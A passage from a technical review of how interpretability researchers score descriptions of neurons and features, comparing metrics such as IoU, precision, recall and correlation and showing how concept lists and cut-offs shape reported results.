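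The two measures gave very different results on the 512 units of ResNet-18's last layer. A three-concept formula beat the single-concept label for 99.8% of units when scored by IoU, but for only 43% when scored by detection accuracy. In AlexNet the figures were 100% and 61%. So much of the apparent gain from longer formulas depends on the measure.

Detection accuracy also depends on the length of the description. Suppose the dog unit is also active on 60 of 200 cat images, and no image contains both animals. Changing the description from "dogs" to "dogs or cats" then lowers precision from 0.50 to 260/600 = 0.43 but raises IoU from 0.286 to 260/840 = 0.31. When two concepts never occur together, the precision of "A or B" lies between the precisions of A and B, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Most of the formulas that La Rosa and colleagues examined use "or".

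Makinwa and colleagues also checked which score correlates with correct predictions. For each unit, they measured the network's prediction accuracy on the images where the unit was active and its concept was present. Across units with single-concept labels, prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with detection accuracy and only 0.04 with IoU. They conclude that detection accuracy better reflects what the network uses. But the network's task was to recognise scenes, and any activity overlaps a scene label, so units with scene labels could have high detection accuracy and high prediction accuracy for that reason alone.

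The term "detection accuracy" has since changed meaning. In the 2023 paper by La Rosa and colleagues, it is measured over pixels, and the older measure over images is called "samples coverage". For the same single-concept labels in ResNet-18, the pixel version averages 0.15 and the image version 0.58.

### Scores without an activation cut-off

Correlation needs neither of the first two cut-offs, because it uses the activations and the raters' fractions as they are. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids only the need to choose a single activation cut-off. A researcher loosens that cut-off one image at a time, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, but each image still needs a yes-or-no label for the concept.

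With correlation, nobody can improve the score by choosing a convenient cut-off, and the middle of the activation range counts as well as the top. However, the scores are harder to interpret. Suppose the dog unit's activation is 10 on the top 100 images, 1 on the next 400 and 0 on the rest. Its correlation with "dog" is 0.48, which doesn't reveal that nine in ten of the images that activate it most show dogs. If the ranking stayed the same but the activation were 1 on all 500 images, the correlation would be 0.42.

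The area under the precision-recall curve is also about 0.42 for this unit, if the dogs are spread evenly within each part of the ranking. An unrelated unit would get about 0.04, because that is the share of images with dogs. For a concept present in half of all images, an unrelated unit would get about 0.5, so 0.42 would be worse than chance.

AUC, another measure that needs no activation cut-off, gives a much higher score. It is the chance that an image with a dog outranks one without, which is about 0.80 here even though only 40% of the top 500 images show dogs. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) compared labels chosen by AUC and by IoU. In one example, IoU gave "car" and AUC gave "ocean". The labels with the highest AUC mostly had low IoU, which the paper presents as a limitation of IoU. It could equally be a limitation of AUC, which fails one of Oikarinen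 and colleagues' sanity checks.

None of these measures removes the detector cut-off, which is needed again whenever someone counts good descriptions. OpenAI set it at 0.8 when it counted them for GPT-2.

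## What each metric rewards and misses

Measures that need an activation cut-off disagree about the dog unit as widely as those that don't. The table below scores three descriptions of the original unit. Of the 10,000 images, 500 activate the unit and 400 contain dogs, with 200 doing both. "Photographs" fits every image, and "unicorns" fits none.

| Metric | "Dogs" | "Photographs" | "Unicorns" |
|---|---|---|---|
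| Recall | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.05 | Undefined |
| IoU | 0.286 | 0.05 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.444 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlation | 0.42 | Undefined | Undefined |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the description and the unit agree. For "dogs" it is (200 + 9,300)/10,000 = 0.95. "Unicorns" also scores 0.95, because none of the images shows a unicorn and the unit is inactive on 9,500 of them. Most units are inactive on most inputs, so almost any description of something rare will have high accuracy.

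Correlation, when both lists contain only ones and zeros, compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance. An unrelated unit and concept of these sizes would share about 500 × 400/10,000 = 20 images, and the dog unit shares 200. With *n* for the total number of inputs, the formula is:

correlation = (*n* · *n*(*ac*) − *n*(*a*) · *n*(*c*)) / √(*n*(*a*) · (*n* − *n*(*a*)) · *n*(*c*) · (*n* − *n*(*c*)))

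This gives 0.42. "Photographs" and "unicorns" have no correlation with anything, because their lists never vary.

F1 and IoU contain the same information. Let *T* be the overlap and *S* the sum *n*(*a*) + *n*(*c*). Then IoU is *T*/(*S* − *T*) and F1 is 2*T*/*S*, so F1 = 2 · IoU/(1 + IoU). If one description has a higher IoU than another, it also has a higher F1. But F1 is the larger number whenever the overlap is partial. An IoU of 0.286 is an F1 of 0.444, and Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 would be an F1 of 0.077.

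IoU and F1 rank descriptions of a single unit in the same order, but they can rank methods differently when researchers average scores over units. If one method gets IoUs of 0 and 0.64 on two units and another gets 0.30 on both, the first has the higher mean IoU (0.32 versus 0.30) but the lower mean F1 (0.39 versus 0.46).

### One quantity with two names

Some published papers swap the terms "precision" and "recall." Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for the share of a unit's most activating images that show the concept. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, call the same share "precision." They took the term from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), which Oikarinen and colleagues list under recall, with a note about the conflicting terms.

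| Quantity | Oikarinen and colleagues | Gale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | Recall | Precision |
| Share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit | Precision | Recall, hit rate or sensitivity |

Balanced accuracy, AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve also have two versions, depending on which list is treated as the truth. To compute AUC, *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* ranks inputs by the unit's activation, whereas van der Ben and colleagues rank them by the scorer's rating. IoU, F1, accuracy and correlation give the same result with either list as the truth.

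### Too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues made up a "pets" unit to show what recall and precision each leave out. The probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

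"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three active images show an animal. Broadening a description can never lower recall, because every active image that matched before still matches. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect precision because the unit is active on every dog and every cat, and precision doesn't depend on what else activates it. Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other description.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A broader description that covers every "stop" got a high interpretability score, because the score depended mostly on recall. The paper calls precision extremely expensive to evaluate when GPT-4 has to simulate the activations.

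A less laborious way to look for missed activity is to write new text and check whether the feature activates. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activate the feature its *sensitivity*. Sensitivity is close to precision, but a bad written description can't lower it because it is measured without one.

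One study tested 2,061 features of an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on new passages that imitated each feature's real examples. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The correlation between the interpretability score and the share of new passages that activated the feature was only 0.24. The failures don't seem to come from bad imitations, since human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

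About 6% of the features that looked good had a serious gap. The share might be higher among features in general because, as Tian and colleagues note, their selection may favour simpler features. They had to drop nearly four fifths of their original sample, keeping only features that had enough activating passages and still activated on shortened versions of those passages.

### Removing labels and adding wrong ones

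Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests for any metric. Both start with a unit and its correct concept. In the *missing-labels test*, they delete each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. In the *extra-labels test*, they add the label to randomly chosen other inputs, doubling the number of labels on average, which makes the concept too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change.

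Here is what the changes would do to the dog unit on average. (Its match with "dogs" is far from perfect, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Metric | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| IoU | 0.286 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Correlation | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

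Adding 400 wrong labels raises recall slightly, because a few of them are on active images. Removing half the labels doesn't change precision. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive images, barely changes when the wrong labels are added.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 metrics. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric needed a share above 90% on both tests, averaged over eight settings with real units, and again on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The eight settings were:

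- the output layer of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and a hidden layer of another
- the output layer and a hidden layer of a network trained on Places365
- two sets of detectors for bird attributes such as wing colour
- the output layers of a small and a large version of GPT-2, where each unit predicts one token

The table gives the results on real units for 13 of the metrics.

| Metric | Score fell: labels missing | Score fell: labels added | Passed |
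|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | No |
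| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

(Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. Rank correlation uses the order of the activations and ignores their size.)

Five metrics passed, eleven failed and two were borderline. Precision scored 45.7%, close to chance, because random deletion leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision falls for about half the units and rises for the others.

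### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Most of the failing metrics work well enough when a concept is common. If a unit perfectly matches a concept present in a share γ of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled with that concept lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ/(2(1 − γ)). Both drops are small when the concept is rare, whereas IoU falls by 0.5 whatever γ is.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Fall in accuracy | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in IoU |
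|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The metrics differ in how they treat inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. Accuracy and balanced accuracy count these inputs as successes, while IoU leaves them out. When the concept is rare, there are so many of these inputs that a few wrong labels don't visibly change accuracy or balanced accuracy. Real units show the same pattern. In both bird settings, where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, adding labels lowered balanced accuracy for every unit, but for the small GPT-2 it did so for only 9.7% of units. This matters a great deal for sparse autoencoders, whose features are rarely active.

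The tests require a metric's score to drop by at least 0.001. When labels were added for the ImageNet output units, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for 23% of units and by more than 0.0001 for 99.8%. It nearly always moved in the right direction, but the change was too small to be reliable if the labels contained any noise. Recall never fell, which is a more basic failure, though both metrics count as failing. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because for a rare enough concept the drop in balanced accuracy would be smaller than any fixed threshold.

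Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random labels with real broader categories, which may better resemble real mistakes. They took these from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. On the ImageNet output units, the same metrics passed and the same ones failed. Balanced accuracy scored 65% instead of 0%, perhaps because a real broader category often has far more than twice as many images as the narrower one.

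The passes are averages too. On the output layer of the Places365 network, IoU and F1 fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing. The likely cause is a very strict activation cut-off. If a unit is active on only four images and all four are among the 100 images labeled with its concept, its IoU is 4/100 = 0.040. With half the labels missing, the IoU is about 2/52 = 0.038, so whether the score falls depends largely on which labels happen to be missing. Correlation, which has no such cut-off, fell for 99% of the same units.

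Nobody knows the correct concept for neurons in the two hidden layers. Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU instead, which gave IoU an advantage in those layers.

### Units whose concept is known

A metric should at least pass both tests, but passing them doesn't show that it will pick the right description from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units whose correct description is known in advance, such as a classifier's output unit for "beagle". They scored every unit against every description on the list and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and close to 0 if the scores are random.

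Averaged over ten setups, correlation scored highest (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), the area under the precision-recall curve (0.841), and F1 and IoU (both 0.814). Recall scored 0.672, and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.661. Precision scored 0.804, almost as high as IoU, although it had failed a sanity test, so the sanity tests are only a rough guide to how well a metric finds the right answer.

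Recall's average score hides how poorly the metric handles overly broad descriptions. Recall scored 0.999 with 1,000 ImageNet classes as units and descriptions, but only 0.083 when the researchers added 400 broader categories, because "dog" has at least as much recall as "beagle" for a unit that detects beagles. Correlation fell only from 1.000 to 0.940.

Adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units cut the result for cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other metrics unchanged. This shift has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting a constant. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend correlation, which is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's mean.

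The known-concept test relies heavily on output units, which are trained to match a label. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ systematically from output units, and Gale and colleagues found some evidence of this in AlexNet, an image network from 2012. They showed volunteers computer-generated images that strongly activate a unit. Among units for which the volunteers consistently saw an object, that object matched the class of the most activating photograph for 95% of output units, but for only 23% to 34% of units in two hidden layers.

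Metrics that need an activation cut-off were also given the value that worked best on a small sample of units with known answers, help that a researcher studying hidden units wouldn't have.

### What the better metrics cost

Human studies mostly settle for recall because it takes far less labelling. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that measuring the correlation for a single unit and description would cost about $600, with three raters checking each of 50,000 images at $0.004 a rating. Measuring recall on the top 0.5% of those images would cost $3. They reduced the cost of correlation to less than a dollar by choosing carefully which images to show, but with an expected error of 12% to 16%.

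Rater errors are the other difficulty. The crowd workers in this study gave the wrong label about 13% of the time. Suppose one of them labels all 10,000 images in the dog example, with the same error rate on every image. The worker finds 348 of the 400 dogs and mistakenly labels 1,248 other images as dogs. Correlation drops from 0.42 to 0.17 and IoU from 0.286 to 0.11, while recall rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. A metric computed over the whole collection is affected by all its labelling errors, so a low correlation from a single round of crowdsourced labels could be due to rater error.

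Testing a description with generated images of dogs, for example, brings a related problem, because the dogs in ordinary photographs have no label. Researchers who use generated images tend to choose metrics that missing labels barely affect, such as mean activation difference, but that insensitivity also makes these metrics fail the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall with human raters, then combining the two into F1.

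### Selective units that make poor detectors

Gale and colleagues showed how much the choice of metric can change a study's conclusion. Some researchers had reported that hidden units of image networks act as "object detectors". To check this, Gale's team measured several kinds of selectivity for over 5,000 hidden units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

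One of the measures, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares a unit's mean activation on a class, μ(*A*), with its mean on everything else, μ(*not A*):

CCMAS = (μ(*A*) − μ(*not A*)) / (μ(*A*) + μ(*not A*))

In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 of them had more than 90% of their 60 most activating images in a single class. The highest CCMAS of any hidden unit was 0.94, but only 11 of that unit's top 100 images belonged to the class in question. A unit that responded to only one photograph would get a perfect 1. Across units, CCMAS correlated at 0.38 with the share of top images from one class, and most other pairs of measures correlated less strongly.

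The clearest case is a unit that seems to detect monarch butterflies. Of its 60 most activating photographs, 59 show monarchs, well above the 75% that *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* required of a detector. By Oikarinen and colleagues' definitions, recall at that cut-off is 59/60 = 0.98, but precision is 59/1,241 = 0.05 because the set contains 1,241 monarchs. IoU is also 0.05. The unit didn't respond at all to 72 of the monarchs.

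A looser cut-off includes more monarchs but also many more other images. Gale and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest *informedness*, which is the share of monarchs above the cut-off minus the share of other photographs above it. At that cut-off, over 99% of the images that activate the unit show something else. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs, and a cut-off that included just 5% of the others would include 36,000 of them. Informedness does not adjust for how rare a class is, and it is a rescaled form of the version of balanced accuracy that fails the missing-labels test. The 99% therefore reflects the choice of cut-off as much as the unit. A cut-off chosen for the best F1 would probably lie between this one and the stricter one.

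Their other evidence doesn't depend on that choice. For each unit, they counted how many images of a class activated it more strongly than any image from outside the class. The best result for any hidden unit was 8% of the class, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, though they admit that this depends on what "object detector" means. Under a more modest standard they mention, a detector needs some cut-off that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Any unit that met this standard would have an IoU above 1/3, more than eight times the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires.

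They also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. In a GoogLeNet network trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" (0.11) had no buses among its 100 most activating images. Another, with an IoU of 0.08, had 58. This is weaker evidence than the AlexNet results, because the IoUs came from different images and were computed over pixels. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in a picture labelled as something else counts as a false alarm. Even so, anyone who used IoU to find the network's best bus detector would have picked a unit that responds most strongly to other things.

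Metrics give different results on language models too. When van der Ben and colleagues compared two designs of sparse autoencoder on a small model, the mean simulation scores differed by 0.44 standard deviations and the fuzzing scores by 0.01. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined a suite of metrics that grade whole autoencoders instead of descriptions. The metrics' rankings correlated moderately for very different autoencoders (mean rank correlation 0.44) but much less for similar ones (0.08).

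## How the list of concepts changes scores and counts

The metrics compared so far each grade one description of one unit. Some methods instead grade every concept on a fixed list and keep the highest-scoring one, which inflates the winning score. A longer list may contain a better word for the unit, but it also inflates the score more.

### The best of many chance scores

Suppose a unit responds to none of the concepts on the list, and its scores for them are independent draws from one normal distribution. The probability that all *n* scores are less than *z* standard deviations above the mean is Φ(*z*)ⁿ, where Φ(*z*) is the probability for a single score. This probability falls as *n* grows, so the highest score tends to be higher for a longer list. On average, the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 concepts and about 3.9 for 10,000.

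How much this matters depends on the size of the standard deviation. The correlation between two unrelated lists of *N* values has a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 images and 0.01 for 10,000.

| Concepts tried | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Best chance correlation, 100 images | Best chance correlation, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
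| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 0.039 |

The dog unit's correlation of 0.42 over 10,000 images is far above every value in the last column, so "dogs" didn't get the top score by chance. With only 100 images, the best of 10,000 irrelevant concepts would score almost as high.

Real lists differ from this calculation in two ways. Scores for rare concepts are skewed, because a few chance matches can produce a high IoU but IoU can't fall below 0, so the best of these scores may be higher than the table suggests. Concepts also overlap, which has the opposite effect. "Dog", "puppy" and "pet" apply to many of the same images, so 10,000 concepts provide fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a high score.

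Choosing the concept on one half of the images and scoring it on the other half removes the inflation. If the concept scored highest on the first half only by luck, its expected score on the second half is chance level, however long the list was. The choice is noisier, though, because it is based on only half the images.

The other correction is to measure how well luck alone can do, by shuffling the activations:

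1. Reassign the unit's activations to the images at random and leave the labels where they are. For scores computed over pixels, move whole activation maps, because neighbouring pixels are alike.
2. Search the entire list again and record the best score.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and compare the real best score with the shuffled ones.

Shuffling leaves the labels unchanged, so it accounts for rare and overlapping concepts. If the real score beats 990 of the 1,000 shuffled ones, an unrelated unit would do as well about one time in a hundred. At that threshold, about 20 units in a layer of 2,048 would pass by chance if none of them responded to anything on the list. Shuffling also doesn't measure how good the label is, so the held-out score is still needed for that.

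Bau and colleagues ran a related control on a whole layer. They randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which turned them into 256 mixtures of the original units, and searched the same 1,197 labels for each mixture. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though the mixtures carry the same information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the same group retrained the later layers on a rotated version and got 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation, so the network had lost almost nothing it needed. If a long list were enough to produce the matches, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original units. This is good evidence about the layer as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit got its label by luck.

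### Categories, detectors and unique detectors

Papers often report how many units Network Dissection labels as objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures or colours. The number of concepts listed in each category also affects these counts. Objects account for 584 of the 1,376 category entries and colours for 11. If chance scores were distributed the same way in every category, a unit unrelated to any concept would get an object label 42% of the time and a colour label less than 1% of the time.

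People also described AlexNet's units in their own words, which gives a rough check on the effect of the list. In the last convolutional layer, 114 of the 194 interpretable units (59%) had an object description. In the first layer, only 2 of 57 did, and the other 55 were described as colours or textures. So objects probably do dominate the last layer, and not only because of the list.

Bau and colleagues distinguish *detectors*, the units whose best label passes the IoU cut-off of 0.04, from *unique detectors*, the different concepts among those labels. Four detectors labelled "car" count as one unique detector. Zhou and colleagues give both counts for object labels in AlexNet and ResNet, each trained on the Places scene photographs. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet.

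| | AlexNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 81 | 774 |
| Unique object detectors | 40 | 84 |
| Detectors as a share of units | 32% | 38% |
| Unique detectors as a share of units | 16% | 4% |
| Detectors per unique concept | 2.0 | 9.2 |

ResNet has almost ten times as many object detectors as AlexNet and about twice as many object concepts, but the share of its units that detect objects is only slightly higher. AlexNet has nearly four times as many object concepts per unit. Either network could therefore be called the more interpretable, depending on the measure.

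The choice between counting detectors and counting the concepts they cover also affects which training data look better. ResNet has more object detectors when trained on ImageNet than on Places (858 to 774), but they cover fewer concepts (75 to 84). AlexNet has more object detectors when trained on Places (81 to 49), and they cover more concepts (40 to 21).

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* uses the number of unique detectors as its main measure because it reflects the diversity of the concepts. Dividing this number by the layer's width is fair only if a layer with twice as many units should have twice as many concepts. Bau and colleagues tested something close to this by tripling the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 units. They found many more unique detectors, with similar accuracy, but widening the layer further to 1,024 and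 2,048 units added few. If the number of concepts stays flat from 768 units to 2,048, the ratio drops by 63% even though the network has as many concepts as before.

Ecologists have the same trouble when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one, and they usually handle it by drawing a small sample from the large one. Here that means picking 256 of ResNet's units at random and counting the concepts among them. About 97 of the 256 would be object detectors. If ResNet's 774 detectors were spread evenly over its 84 concepts, the sample would contain about 59 concepts, still well above AlexNet's 40. An uneven spread would lower that number, possibly below 40. The totals alone therefore can't settle the comparison, but a list of how many units match each concept would.

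A fixed list can also hide what the extra units do. Cammarata trained versions of an image network over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that a small version may have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. If the list's only entry for cars is "car", all of those neurons count as one unique detector. Some of ResNet's nine units per concept may well make distinctions that Broden has no label for, and others may be duplicates. Having more units for a concept also doesn't mean that they detect it well. Across object classes in ResNet-152, the correlation between the number of detectors and their average IoU was only 0.08.

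### Merging and splitting concepts

Whoever writes the list of concepts decides how specific they are. Broden, for instance, drops positions such as "left" and "front" from its labels. Making the concepts more or less specific can change a unit's score, its label and whether it is included in the count.

As before, the dog unit is active on 500 images, including 200 of the 400 with dogs and 60 of the 200 with cats, and no image shows both animals. Suppose ten breeds of 40 images each now replace "dog" in the concept list, and the unit is active on 20 images of each breed.

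| Animal labels on the list | Best label | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dog breeds, and "cat" | Cat | 60/640 = 0.094 |
| "Dog" and "cat" | Dog | 200/700 = 0.286 |
| "Dog or cat" as one label | Dog or cat | 260/840 = 0.310 |

With the breeds on the list, the unit is labelled a cat detector, although more than three times as many of its active images show dogs as cats. Each breed scores 20/520 = 0.038 and would miss the 0.04 cut-off even if "cat" were not on the list. With the merged label, the unit would pass a cut-off of 0.30, which it fails with the label "dog".

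Merging or splitting concepts can move the two kinds of count in opposite directions. Merging "dog" and "cat" may turn a unit that failed on both into a detector, but two units that counted as two concepts now count as one. Splitting "dog" by breed may show that one unit responds most to terriers and another to poodles, which adds a unique detector, but it may remove a unit that responds equally to all dogs from the count of detectors.

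### Letting descriptions use "or"

Mu and Andreas keep the same list of concepts but combine them into logical formulas, which makes the search much larger. Their 1,105 concepts can form about 610,000 pairs joined by "and", as many joined by "or", and 1.2 million of the form "A but not B", for a total of 2.4 million descriptions of length two. If chance scores were independent, the expected best score would rise from about 3.3 to about 5.0 standard deviations above the mean. The real rise is probably smaller, because formulas that share a concept have related scores.

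Chance isn't the only reason why longer formulas score higher. Suppose a description has an overlap *T* and a union *U* with the unit's activity, so its IoU is *T*/*U*. Adding "or B", for a concept B that never occurs together with the first, adds B's active part *t* to the overlap and its inactive part *b* − *t* to the union. The IoU rises whenever

*t* / (*b* − *t*) > *T* / *U*

For the dog unit, 60/140 = 0.43 is above 0.286, so adding cats raises the score. The lower the IoU, the easier the condition is to meet. Mu and Andreas found a mean IoU of 0.059 for single concepts. At that level, adding any further concept raises the score if the unit is active on more than about 5.6% of that concept.

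That is still about eleven times the rate expected by chance for a unit active on 0.5% of pixels, so for a common concept the association is probably real. But the condition doesn't test whether the two concepts are related, so it treats "dog or staircase" the same way as "dog or cat". The higher mean IoU of longer formulas may therefore come partly from formulas that list several unrelated things a unit responds to, as well as from better descriptions and luck, and a held-out test removes only the effect of luck.

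Counts of unique detectors are much less informative when descriptions can be formulas that combine concepts. "Water or river" and "water or river, but not blue" count as different descriptions, so almost every unit could have a unique one. A study that allows formulas should also report single-concept results, with both measured at the same cut-off and on images not used in the search.

### Similarity to the class name

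An image classifier's final layer has one unit for each class, so researchers know in advance what each unit should respond to. They often test a method by having it describe these units and measuring how close each description is in meaning to the class name. A text encoder turns both phrases into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The test became standard with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, to pick concepts from a list.

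*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to compare its method, SIEVE, with CLIP-Dissect and several others on ResNet-50. It measures similarity with two encoders, CLIP's own and MPNet, and tries two concept lists: Broden's 1,200 concepts and 3,000 common words. For the second-to-last layer, it also measures the activation rate, which is how often images generated from a description strongly activate the unit.

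| Method and list | CLIP similarity, final layer | MPNet similarity, final layer | Activation rate, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, Broden | 0.794 | 0.454 | 55% |
| SIEVE, Broden | 0.785 | 0.445 | 86% |
| CLIP-Dissect, common words | 0.787 | 0.446 | 58% |
| SIEVE, common words | 0.791 | 0.455 | 86% |

In the final layer, CLIP-Dissect leads with one concept list and SIEVE leads with the other. These gaps are all below 0.01, and a paper that used only one list could have reported either method as the winner, depending on the list.

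The longer list lowered CLIP-Dissect's similarity scores. The best-of-many effect calculated above inflates the score a method uses to choose its concept, but the similarity scores are a separate measure, used to grade the chosen concept. The list also determines which answers are possible. If it lacks "beagle", the best available answer for the beagle unit may be "dog", however good the method is. A list made up of the class names themselves turns the test into multiple choice, with the right answer always among the options.

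Scores also depend on the encoder. FALCON, another method in the comparison, scores 0.70 with CLIP and 0.22 with MPNet. The 0.70 is the lowest CLIP score in the comparison, though it might look high on its own. MILAN, which writes free text, scores higher than Network Dissection with one encoder and lower with the other.

Hidden units have no class names, so this test can't grade their descriptions. Researchers can only hope that a method that does well on the final layer also does well elsewhere, and the comparison by Ji and colleagues gives little support for that. CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE are practically tied on the final layer but 28 percentage points apart on the layer before it, with the list of common words. Another method, WWW, scores higher than DnD on CLIP similarity but has a slightly lower activation rate. Such differences are to be expected, because training pushes each output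 unit to respond to one named class, whereas a hidden unit may respond to a texture, a part or several classes. A method that always gives an object's name therefore has an advantage on the final layer that it may lose on earlier layers.

The activation rates have their own weaknesses, so they don't show that SIEVE's descriptions are 50% better. The rate is a form of precision, which favours narrow descriptions such as "Curly Dense Coat". SIEVE also uses the rate to discard concepts that fail to activate their unit, and skips units whose strongest activations don't stand out from their typical ones. The other methods had no such filters.

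### What "90% of neurons" counts

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits, without a fixed list of concepts, that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Without a list, whoever inspects the neuron decides how finely to divide concepts.

It makes sense to judge a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because they push the network in opposite directions. An active neuron in such a model adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the network's running state, so a negative activation subtracts the vector.

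Still, the share of poles that pass the test can differ from the share of neurons that pass on both sides. If 10% of poles fail, they could belong to as few as 10% of neurons, if both poles of each fail, or as many as 20%, if only one does. So between 80% and 90% of neurons would have one main job on each side. Even these neurons may have two jobs in total, since one that responded to French cities on its positive side and tax law on its negative side would pass on both.

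The rule also depends on what counts as "one job", and Cammarata allows small related offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and sees it as one thing growing, like a branch. In Mu and Andreas's notation, this would be a formula with two "or"s. Cammarata requires the parts to be related, which their formula search does not, so someone has to judge whether they are.

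Weak activations make that judgement harder. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor who looks at weaker activations will find more "related things". Cammarata reports that about 97% of neurons were something other than arbitrary mixtures, based on strong activations alone and relatively small samples. Cammarata thinks a single score isn't that important and kept the number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. Treating it as a precise measurement would be unfair, though many readers probably will.

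In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues state the rule more explicitly, for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trace which parts of the network drive a neuron in each context and which parts use its output, then group similar contexts into "modes". They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that far outweighs the rest in its effect on the network. This way of counting treats a neuron with a rare second function as having mostly one. They also find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd, which supports paying less attention to the middle of the range. They acknowledge that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning or several can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

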